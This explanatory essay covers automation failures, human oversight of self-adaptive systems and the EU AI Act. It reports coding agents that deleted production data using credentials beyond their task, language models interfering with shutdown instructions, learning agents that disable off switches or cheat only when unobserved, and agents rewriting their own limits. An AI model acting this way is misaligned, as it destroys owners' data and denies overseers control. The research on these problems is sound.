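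Reddit was about a third of the way through moving its server registrations to a new directory when about a third of its servers shut down. Puppet, a tool that returned the autoscaler's machine to its specified configuration every half hour, had started the autoscaler again. The autoscaler still used the old directory, where the servers that had moved no longer appeared, so it terminated them.

Reddit's engineers had the authority to stop the autoscaler and a command that worked, but only until Puppet's next run reversed it. If a tool runs every 30 minutes, a ten-minute stop has a one in three chance of overlapping a run, and a stop of half an hour or more is certain to. A suspend switch affects only its own tool, so the engineers needed to suspend Puppet as well, which they hadn't done.

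Most of the servers were easy to recover because the autoscaler started new ones. But it also managed the cache servers, which keep frequently requested data in memory. Their replacements were empty, so requests the caches would normally have answered went to the databases and overloaded them. The Register (2016), citing Reddit's explanation, reported that the site was down for over an hour and wasn't running normally until three hours after the outage began.

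Whether terminating a server could be undone thus depended on what the server held. Williams concludes that servers with their own data need different treatment. He also recommends that a program check, before a destructive action, whether it is about to terminate a large share of all servers. Reddit was building a new autoscaler that would block such an action. A block is better here than a rate limit alone, which would have let the old autoscaler keep terminating healthy servers, only more slowly.

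He also describes an easier remedy. If the engineers had put an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script, the script would have quit without doing anything each time Puppet started it. A second, independent way of stopping a program takes little extra work and protects against whatever might undo the first.

### An emergency switch that took 40 minutes

Google had an emergency switch ready when much of its cloud failed on 12 June 2025. The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota, not in an adaptation plan. But Google's report gives exact times for the emergency stop, which few published accounts do. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a page of updates from a Google customer to its own users, reproduces the report in full.

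On 29 May Google had added a quota check to Service Control. Engineers installed it region by region to catch any fault early, but the new code ran only if a certain kind of policy existed. None did yet, so the gradual rollout did not test the code. The code also had a "red-button", Google's term for a switch that turns off that part of the program.

At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed worldwide and crashed again each time it restarted.

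| Time since the start | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They knew the cause and had begun to prepare the switch |
| 25 minutes | The switch was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The rollout was complete and regions were starting to recover |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The slowest region had fully recovered |

Google's engineers diagnosed the fault quickly, but 30 of the first 40 minutes went into the switch that made the system ignore the faulty policy, 15 to prepare it and 15 to roll it out. Such a policy could reach every region in seconds. In the shop example, the engineer spent nearly all the time noticing and understanding the problem, and the stop command took 12 seconds. A team that wants its stop to be useful should measure how fast changes spread and how long the stop takes, and slow down the changes if it can't speed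 up the stop.

The switch also removed only the cause of the outage. In the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed. The copies weren't built to wait for random lengths of time before trying again. Engineers had to restrict the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. According to Google's preliminary figures, which TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) repeats, every region except the slowest had recovered by 12:48 PM, about two hours after the outage began.

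Customers had trouble finding out what was happening. Google's status page depended on the infrastructure that had failed, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

Google froze all changes to Service Control, and all manual policy updates, until it could repair the system. It promised to spread such data gradually in future and to install new code switched off by default. It also wants Service Control to "fail open", letting requests through if a check breaks down. This makes sense for a quota, because at worst some customers use more than they have paid for. It would be dangerous for a check on who may delete data, so the shop's approval gate for deletions should refuse everything when it breaks, even if the owners let a broken spending check fail open.

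### A controller that refused the staff's command

On 20 October 2026, a building that houses part of Google's London region lost power. Google Cloud (2026) reports that its staff tried to intervene within minutes but that the control system blocked them.

The building normally has two supply lines, with batteries and diesel generators as backup. One line, B, was out of use for repairs, with its circuit breaker open. When a cable fault cut off line A, a controller should have started the generators. But its sensor on line B was on the far side of the open breaker, where there was still voltage, so the controller registered the building as powered and did not start them. When the staff tried to switch to a third, standby supply by remote command, the controller blocked the command for the same reason.

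The batteries lasted about five minutes. The staff realised that the batteries would run out before anyone could solve the problem remotely, so they transferred the building to the standby supply themselves. That supply restored power 61 minutes after the failure. The cloud services took much longer to return because storage devices that had lost power abruptly had to recover first, and customers were disrupted for 6 hours and 8 minutes.

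A second controller stood by in case the first failed, but it ran identical logic and used the same sensors, so it produced the same wrong result. An identical backup protects against a breakdown but doesn't correct a mistake in the design. AWS's three Enactors had a similar weakness.

The interlock that blocked the command prevents two supplies from connecting at the same time, so removing it would make a different accident possible. A manual procedure that doesn't depend on the faulty reading is better, provided that people can complete it before the batteries run out. Google corrected the logic to also account for the position of the breakers, wrote manual steps designed to fit within the battery time, and had staff begin practicing them twice per shift.

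### Agents that deleted live data

Software agents built on language models have caused smaller failures, some devastating for the owners. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is an account by Crane, the company's founder. The agent, Cursor running the language model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data at Railway, which hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups Crane could see.

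At least four safeguards should have protected PocketOS's data. The agent was instructed not to run destructive commands unless asked, but instructions don't prevent a model from issuing a command. The test environment was separate from the live one, but the token worked in both. Backups existed, but the same deletion affected them. Finally, Railway, the hosting company, let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's response, explains that this applied to deletions through its website. The agent had used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate.

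The two accounts disagree about whether Railway let users restrict tokens. Crane, who had created the token to manage domain names, writes that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab writes that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, and that this one had the broadest access available. He concedes that the website did not make clear which kind to choose. Even a project token might have allowed the deletion if it covered the project with the live database.

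Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession", a text in which it listed the rules it had broken. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything afterwards, so the confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. But he is right that the limits belong in the access tokens and the interface, where a model can't ignore them.

People could make the same mistake. Eleven days earlier, a customer had posted *Postgress volume lost* (2026) on Railway's support forum after deleting the wrong volume, which contained live data. An employee replied that the deletion command was immediate and permanent, so Railway knew about the hazard before an agent drew wide attention to it.

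More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes a post of 27 April in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, however the command is sent, and also delays the deletion of backups. Whatever the agent does, the owner has two days to notice a mistaken deletion, which previously took nine seconds.

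In an earlier case, the agent's user had created the risk himself. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how an agent, Claude Code, wiped the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, his online course platform, while he was moving another website to AWS. The agent was using Terraform, which creates and destroys infrastructure according to written specifications. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a mistake in setting up a new laptop, which left the tool without correct information about what was real and what was safe to delete. As a result, a command meant to remove duplicates deleted the live system.

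According to Tom's Hardware, the agent had advised against running the two sites on shared infrastructure, but Grigorev had decided that separate setups weren't worth the trouble or cost. The deletion also removed the database's recovery snapshots. AWS helped him recover the data, and he wrote that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

In both cases, the command that deleted the data also deleted, or at least hid, the backups the owner could access, so he needed the provider's help. The shop's owners could avoid this by keeping one backup under a separate account that the managing system has no credentials for.

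OpenAI, too, paused work with its most capable models in September 2026, after agents had exceeded their limits.

### How long anyone had

Four of these failures have times precise enough to compare:

| Failure | Time until harm began | Time until a remedy took effect |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, empty address | None | 2 h 37 min |
| Google, Service Control | A few minutes at most | 40 min |
| Google, London power | 7 min | 61 min |
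| PocketOS | 9 s | About 3 days |

Nobody watching could have vetoed the first, second or fourth in time. In London, the staff acted before the harm began and might have prevented it if the controller had accepted their command or if they had had a practiced manual procedure.

People were more effective against harm that kept repeating. AWS's engineers switched off the function hours late, but doing so still returned the healthy machines to service and prevented further wrong failovers. A right to stop is therefore more useful when a managing system makes many small, reversible changes than when it can do all its damage with a single command.

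Several of the failures also involved automation that removed something based on wrong or outdated information. AWS's clean-up deleted a plan that had just come back into use, and Reddit's autoscaler terminated servers that had only changed directories. Both relied on indirect evidence: the plan's age and the servers' entries in a directory. A direct check just before the deletion, such as whether a server was still answering requests, would have been slower but much more reliable.

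### The failures nobody reports

Companies write long reports about outages that customers noticed, but not about the times a managing system replaced a broken server in a minute. These accounts are therefore not evidence that automation usually fails and people usually rescue it.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 faults a year and an engineer needs 20 minutes to repair each one, or 333 hours in all. A managing system repairs 990 of them in a minute each but makes the other ten worse, so that engineers need two hours for each. The total is now 16.5 + 20 = 36.5 hours, and even an extra 15-hour outage would raise it to only 51.5 hours. Yet only the ten bad cases would lead to a written report, and in all ten the automation would have failed and a person would have fixed the fault.

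The calculation counts only hours of disruption. If one of the ten cases destroyed the only copy of all the order records, the hours saved on the other 990 faults wouldn't make up for it.

Published accounts of failures also leave out the cases where people intervened successfully. If an engineer stops a bad plan before anything breaks, there is no outage to explain, so these accounts can't show how often oversight works. Two deletions by coding agents also don't show how often agents delete things, because nobody has counted the sessions in which they didn't.

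*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes the routine operation of language-model agents that repair network faults at a large cloud provider. One agent classifies the incident, another plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth verifies the result. The system records a device's configuration before changing it and restores it automatically if the verification fails or the network's condition worsens. It blocks any action whose estimated blast radius is too large and passes the incident to a person.

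The results are favourable:

| Measure | Result | What would help to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents resolved without a person | Over 90% of well-understood types | The share of all incidents that are well understood |
| Actions taken when none was needed | Under 5%, none with an effect customers could see | The number of actions |
| Blocked actions | No potentially harmful action went ahead without "appropriate verification" | How many the system blocked, and how many of those were harmless |
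| Rollbacks | "A small percentage" of attempts, all completed in time | What had gone wrong in each case |
| Time to resolve | From hours down to minutes | Whether people had handled equally easy incidents |

Malik, the paper's only author, works for Microsoft's Azure Networking, so these figures come from inside the industry and have had no independent check. They also come without the totals needed to interpret them. If the well-understood types make up 60 percent of incidents, a 90 percent success rate on those types means the agents resolve 54 percent of all incidents. As with the small live tests of the microkernel, a record of no visible harm means little without the number of actions.

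Malik's method for extending the agents' authority is more informative than his results. The agents start by only giving advice. If they perform well for long enough on a type of incident, they may act on it with approval, later with a review afterwards, and finally alone. If they fail too often on that type, the system reduces their authority for it without waiting for a person to intervene, and if failures rise everywhere, it can limit them to giving advice again.

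One measure for promotion is how rarely people override the agents. The studies of approval requests suggest that this number can be low because the agents are good or because people have stopped looking. In the second case, the agents would gain authority just when they had lost their supervision. The other measures reward a good record, but a good record doesn't rule out failure. AWS's Enactors presumably had an excellent one until the night when a delay and a clean-up coincided.

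## Can a system learn to avoid an override or change its own limits?

Overrides can be rare because the agents work well or because people aren't paying attention. They can also be rare because the planner, if it learns from experience, has learned to choose actions that nobody gets a chance to override. It can learn this from records in which being stopped by a person looks like a bad result, even if it has no desire for independence.

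### How a stop enters the data

Many learning planners use reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually favours the actions that bring the most reward. Suppose the shop's planner learns this way, and the engineer often stops it from restarting the checkout service because she worries about orders in progress. If the log records each stopped restart as if it had happened, restarts will seem to achieve nothing most of the time, so the planner will choose them less often. It may also learn that deleting the service's copies, which Kubernetes then replaces, has the same effect as a restart and doesn't go through her console.

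*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

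Orseau and Armstrong point out that deleting the interrupted attempts from the data is likely to introduce another bias. If the engineer stops restarts mostly at busy times, only the restarts from quiet times remain, and the planner learns that restarting the checkout is harmless.

### Safe interruptibility

Their solution treats a stop as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. The shop's log would then show that the planner waited, not that it tried to restart the service and failed. While someone is calling for an interruption, the agent follows a substitute policy, such as standing still, with probability θ, and its own policy otherwise.

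An agent is safely interruptible if θ, the probability that it obeys an interruption, can rise towards 1 over time while its own policy still approaches the best one for a world without further interruptions. This must hold for any interruptions and any substitute policy.

θ has to start below 1 because a planner whose restarts always get stopped never finds out what a restart does. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient is θ = 1 − c ÷ √n, where n counts the agent's visits to a situation and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent still ignores one stop in ten after 100 visits, and one in 100 after 10,000. No shop should accept that from a stop button, so a planner of this kind should do its early learning on a test system.

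Whether an algorithm is safely interruptible depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate the value of an action as

reward now + γ × value of the next action

where γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best next action available, whatever happens in practice. Sarsa uses the next action actually taken, including one that a person has forced.

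Suppose the planner has to drain traffic from the checkout before restarting it. The restart is worth 10, waiting is worth 0, and adding servers instead is worth 5. The engineer stops 80 percent of the restarts, and the log records each stop as waiting. Leaving out the discount, the two methods reach different conclusions:

| | Estimated value of draining | What the planner learns to do |
|---|---|---|
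| Q-learning | 10 | Drain and restart |
| Sarsa | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 | Add servers |

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if, among other conditions, it keeps trying every action in every situation and can get from any situation to any other. The second condition rules out permanent damage, so the proof doesn't cover a planner that can delete the only copy of the shop's data. They also prove that standard Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, but that a small change makes it so. The changed version updates its estimates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one a person forced.

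*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test of whether an agent learns to avoid interruption. The agent crosses a grid on which one square interrupts it half the time, but it can take a longer path to press a button that disables the interruption. An agent trained with Q-learning should ignore the button, while one trained with Sarsa should use it. The usual explanation was that Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn about one way of behaving while following another.

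Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation is incomplete. They compared two versions of Sarsa, both on-policy, and found that only one learned to disable the switch. What matters is whether the algorithm's objective takes the modified actions into account. They also tested the algorithms on a grid with a bottle of whisky, which gives a small reward but makes the agent's later moves mostly random:

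| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with its own intended actions | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with the actions carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies (trial and error on whole policies) | Yes | No |

The algorithms that ignored the switch also ignored damage to themselves. A shop planner that disregards the engineer's stops would also disregard an executor's frequent failures to carry out restarts, if the log records both in the same way. The designers can avoid this by recording a stop as a changed action and a failed command as the result of the action the planner chose.

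In another experiment, Langlois and Everitt had a supervisor test the agent in simulation and abort the real run if it cheated there. The agent could get more reward by cheating at its task than by doing it properly. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in simulation and cheated in reality. Q-learning produced an agent that cheated in both, so the supervisor caught it. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning result arguably preferable because it exposes the faulty reward.

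Safe interruptibility is harder to achieve when several programs are learning. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions that are sufficient for it when the agents learn about joint actions, but not when each learns independently. Independent agents can still be safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and remove the affected observations. If the shop's autoscaler and its repair planner both learn, each one's data should therefore also record when the other was stopped.

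Safe interruptibility has a drawback for the engineer. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct and that the agent should learn nothing from interruptions. But she may be stopping the restarts because they lose orders, which the reward doesn't count. A safely interruptible planner will keep proposing restarts, and she will have to keep stopping them until someone corrects the reward or forbids the action.

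### The off-switch game

An agent could instead treat a stop as evidence about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a person's benefit without knowing exactly what benefits her. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off.

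Suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot's choices then have these average values:

| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a judge who errs at rate e | 6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e | 6 − 10e |

Deferring is better than acting when 6 − 10e is above 2, which means when e is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome of the plan.

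The type of error matters too. In Anthropic's test of approval requests, people refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If the engineer refused bad plans at the same rate but approved every good one, deferring to her would be worth 6 − 0.864 × 4 = 2.54, still more than 2. Even an inattentive reviewer is worth asking if she rarely refuses good plans and the delay reduces the value by less than 0.54.

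The more confident the robot is in its plan, the more accurate the engineer must be for it to defer to her. If the plan is good with probability 0.95, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, where e is her error rate, so the robot will bypass her if she errs more than 5 percent of the time. Bypassing a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But suppose the robot believes the probability is 0.95 when it is really 0.6, and the engineer errs 10 percent of the time. The robot will act, for an average of 2, when deferring would have averaged 5.

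Making the robot extremely uncertain isn't a solution either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, more uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the robot needs some uncertainty to leave its switch alone when the person is imperfectly rational.

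### Objections to relying on deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention as a weakness that the robot in their game can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

The robot's model of what people value may also be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a one in ten chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the agent counts a large loss as a gain. An order to shut down doesn't help, because the agent calculates a gain whatever it learns from the order about the person's wishes. In 5 percent of cases this leads to a loss of 50, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, while the most the agent can ever gain is 2.

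If the designers hard-code the agent to obey the shutdown order, the average result rises to 0.9. The loss returns if the agent can take a route where nobody can give the order. Carey also tried compensating the agent for the reward it would lose by shutting down, but then it avoided the button for even a trivial benefit. He concludes that shutdown should depend on one small verified module rather than on the whole system of values being right.

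In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objects that the robot may not value information, for instance if its designers have made it especially averse to the worst outcomes. It may also misunderstand the answer. In one of his examples, an assistant treats all values from −10 to 90 as equally likely for what a hotel booking is worth to its user. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. A 2 percent chance of confusing yes and no would lower the value of asking to about 39.7, so the assistant would book without asking.

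The robot may also know something that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The code works on only one of two operating systems, each equally likely. The assistant knows which system the code suits, and the user knows which one she has:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
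|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the user should agree only if she has the new system, which gives an average of 1. If it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average is 1.75, so even a perfectly helpful assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational user.

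If the assistant tells her which code it has, she can approve exactly the matching cases, which gives an average of 2 and makes asking the best choice again. This is a good reason to put the planner's evidence in the approval request. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the person only some of the missing information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best strategy less deferential.

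*The shutdown problem* (2024) makes a more general argument, proving that agents which meet a few harmless-looking conditions will often try to stop people from pressing a shutdown button or to get it pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

One reply is that designers can train systems to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that the result of the off-switch game depends on the game's assumptions, and also presents AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make deference stable. In experiments so far, some language models have interfered with shutdown instructions while others have complied, and the results also vary with the wording of the instruction.

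All these agents can affect their own switch or a person's chance to use it. If none of the shop planner's actions can do either, its incentives matter much less. Removing that ability looks more dependable than trying to prove that the planner will never use it, but the designers then have to find every indirect route the planner could take, such as deleting the checkout's copies instead of restarting the service.

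### Who may write to the limits?

The limits need the same protection as the switch. Suppose a configuration file sets the shop's minimum number of database copies to 2. If the managing system can edit that file, changing the 2 to a 1 is the quickest way to make a forbidden plan acceptable. A language model whose plan fails with the message "minimum copies: 2" might treat the number as a mistake and change it. PegasusAI Studio restricted its agent's file access for a similar reason.

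In a MAPE-K loop, it would be safer to keep the original limits in a separate store than in the shared knowledge, where the managing system writes its measurements and models. The program that checks plans would use the original, and the planner would read a copy. The managing system's account should not be able to write to the separate store, restore an old version of it, grant permissions to other accounts, or replace the checking program. If the checking program can't read the store, it should refuse any plan that could do lasting harm.

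Requirements still have to change as the business does, and the managing system can help by proposing changes. If it has hit the limit of 20 servers on six Fridays, it can report this and suggest raising the limit to 26. Li and colleagues say language models could be used to infer users' preferences from their feedback. An inferred preference should also remain a proposal until a person approves it. The engineer might override the energy-saving plan every evening because she dislikes it or because one faulty server makes it unsafe, and only her dislike would be a reason to change the goals.

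A request to change a limit should show the old and new values, the reason, and which past plans would have had a different outcome. The owner's approval then creates a new version of the limit, which the managing system can read but not edit. Temporary changes should expire automatically, so that a limit raised for one sale doesn't stay raised all year.

### An admission gate for self-made changes

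Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, tests a system that may rewrite parts of itself within fixed bounds. The design is for language-model agents that help lenders check borrowers. The agents may change their harness, which consists of their instructions, tool-calling logic, and combination of components. They may not change the language model's weights, the list of possible edits, the component library, or the rule for admitting changes.

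Every proposed change has to pass an admission gate, which tests it on past cases. First, the change must reduce the kind of error that prompted it:

improvement = (errors corrected − errors introduced) ÷ relevant cases

The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for this figure must be above zero, and the new version may fail on at most 0.5 percent of the cases that the current version gets right. The gate logs its decision before anything goes live, and each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone checking the log can detect a deleted or reordered entry.

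Akhtyamov simulated alerts about company owners. The system had to flag owners who held a stake of at least 25 percent and showed certain warning signs, and clear the rest. Then a supervisor reinterpreted the rule, for example by raising the threshold or counting stakes held through a chain of companies. The old version now flagged too many people.

One proposed repair would have stopped treating a formal designation, one type of warning sign, as a reason to flag anyone. It removed 287 false alarms and introduced four, so it passed the first test. But it would have made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9 percent) wrong, so the gate rejected it. The system later proposed a component that calculated stakes along the whole chain. This made only 21 correct decisions (0.31 percent) wrong, and the gate admitted it.

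For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a simpler check that admitted any change with fewer visible errors in recent cases:

| Over 90 runs | With the gate | With the simpler check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Admitted changes that increased errors on other past cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with over 10% of necessary flags missed | 0 | 49 |

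The simpler check failed because analysts reviewed every flag but only 5 percent of the cleared cases. The system received feedback on nearly all its false alarms but few of its misses, so flagging fewer people seemed to improve its results. The shop's planner could make a similar mistake if it learned from customers' complaints, because customers who give up and leave rarely complain.

People also had to write down the new rule for the gate to work. When the gate tested changes against the old rule's answers, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 instances of the exactly correct version. Once the new rule was written, a program could use it to relabel the past cases. People therefore decided what counted as correct, and the system searched for a way to achieve it.

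The study supports this division of work more strongly than it supports the zero in the table. The past cases used to look for harmful changes came from the same stream as those used by the gate, and Akhtyamov acknowledges that this makes the test weak. Everything was simulated, the proposals came from a random search rather than a language model, and the library always contained the correct component. The experiment had no human approval step, so it can't show whether a reviewer would have understood the changes. Akhtyamov argues that fixing the possible changes beforehand suits EU rules on changes planned in advance.

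### When a fixed limit becomes wrong

In the hardest version of the ownership rule, the gate blocked the correct repair in five of ten runs, because the repair changed so many decisions that random errors in the simulation pushed it over the gate's 0.5 percent tolerance. False alarms stayed at 18.1 percent on average, compared with 2.1 percent for the correct version. The system made about 500 avoidable errors per run while adapting. It would have made about 408 if an engineer had installed the correct version 2,000 cases late.

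With the tolerance doubled to 1 percent, the gate admitted the correct repair in all ten runs and still admitted no harmful change. But the simulation contained no harmful change that only the stricter limit would have stopped, so this doesn't show that 1 percent is safe in general. Akhtyamov suggests adjusting the tolerance to the random error expected for each change. That could work if people set the formula and the system can't influence the error estimate. Otherwise, the system could loosen its own limit by making its measurements noisier.

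The shop faces the same choice with its limit of 20 servers. Suppose a sale needs 26, customers try to place 30 orders a minute, and orders fall in proportion to the missing servers. The shop loses about seven orders a minute, or roughly 170 by the time a sleeping engineer wakes up and raises the limit. Without any limit, a faulty sensor reading could cause the system to request 80 servers. The owners could approve in advance a second limit of 30 servers that applies only while both processor use and completed orders are rising. A faulty processor reading alone would not raise the limit, and the system could add servers for the sale without waking the engineer.

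## Who has a legal right to intervene?

Company policy usually determines who may pause a plan or raise a server limit. For some systems, the law also governs intervention. It can require that the people who run a system be able to stop it, entitle someone to a human review of a decision about them, or let a public authority order a system off the market.

| Who | What they may demand | From whom | How fast it can work |
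|---|---|---|---|
| The person operating the system | The means to understand, overrule and stop it | The company that supplies it and the company that uses it | Seconds or minutes |
| The person whom a decision affects | A human review of that decision | The organisation that made it | Usually within a month |
| A public authority | Information, corrections, withdrawal or recall | The supplier, and in some cases the user | Weeks or months |

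Only the operator can intervene in a plan while it is running, but her right to do so is the least direct. It comes from duties placed on companies by the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. If her system lacks a required stop function, she may complain to an authority, but the Act gives her no claim of her own against the supplier.

Authorities have broader powers but use them more slowly. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines recall in a way that can include disabling a system customers already use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets the Commission's AI Office penalise some companies that ignore its orders by up to 5 percent of their average daily turnover for each day. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act,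 the Office has four months to say whether it will. That may be soon enough to deal with a dangerous product, but it is too slow for Friday's database move.

### What Article 14 requires

The Act's rule on human oversight applies only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer, which uses the system, assigns those people. The provider has to enable them to:

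- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The words "safe state" in the last item matter because halting the shop's database move at the wrong moment would leave the shop closed. If Article 14 applied to the shop, its supplier would have to plan safe stopping points as well as provide a stop button.

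The article doesn't generally require approval before the system acts, so a system with a human on the loop can comply. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Providers also have considerable leeway. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider must equip the people overseeing it only "as appropriate and proportionate". There is no maximum response time. European standards bodies are working out the details, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) found that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on AI agents.

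The provision on over-reliance looks weakest, because it aims only to make people aware of the problem. In the coding experiment described earlier, participants knew that the automatic checks were incomplete but still missed most of the hidden errors.

### Why most infrastructure automation falls outside

Article 14 applies only to software that is an AI system as the Act defines it. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. These systems may also adapt after deployment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that AI agents meet every part of this definition, so a language model that plans server repairs would count. Kubernetes' autoscaler probably wouldn't, because it only calculates the result of a formula that people wrote in full.

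The system must also be high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment, education or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. AI in critical infrastructure, including digital infrastructure, counts as a high-risk use only if it is a safety component.

The 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component". A safety component is either meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or endangers them if it fails. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The shop's managing system fits this exclusion, because if it fails, pages load slowly and the owners lose sales, but nobody gets hurt. Even before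 the amendment, Nannini and colleagues did not list agents for coding and infrastructure work as high-risk, though other laws may apply to them, such as EU rules on the cybersecurity of digital products.

A recital of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, mentions software that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres as a possible safety component. Article 14 could therefore apply to a centre's fire alarm software but not to the software that decides which of its servers run. The Act is harder to apply to a program that shifts electricity around a grid to save money. The exception for dangerous failures should apply if a mistake could cut off a hospital, even though the supplier may call the program's work optimisation. The Act doesn't specify how indirect the danger may be, so it is unclear whether the exception also covers the ordinary cloud services that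 hospitals depend on.

Here is how the rules would probably apply to several systems:

| Self-adaptive system | Probable position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Autoscaler with a fixed formula | Not an AI system |
| Language-model agent that repairs the shop's servers | An AI system, but not high-risk |
| AI that ranks job applicants and adjusts its own criteria | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
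| AI in a medical device that needs outside certification | High-risk, with duties from 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component of an industrial robot | Matching requirements under machinery law, due by 2 August 2028 |

Duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As a result, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone as of October 2026.

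Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit by then may keep selling the same model if the design is unchanged. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. It is unclear how the exemption applies to software that changes itself. A managing system might replace half its strategies over two years without its supplier releasing a new version, and the supplier would have an incentive to argue that the design had not changed.

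### Changes approved in advance

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

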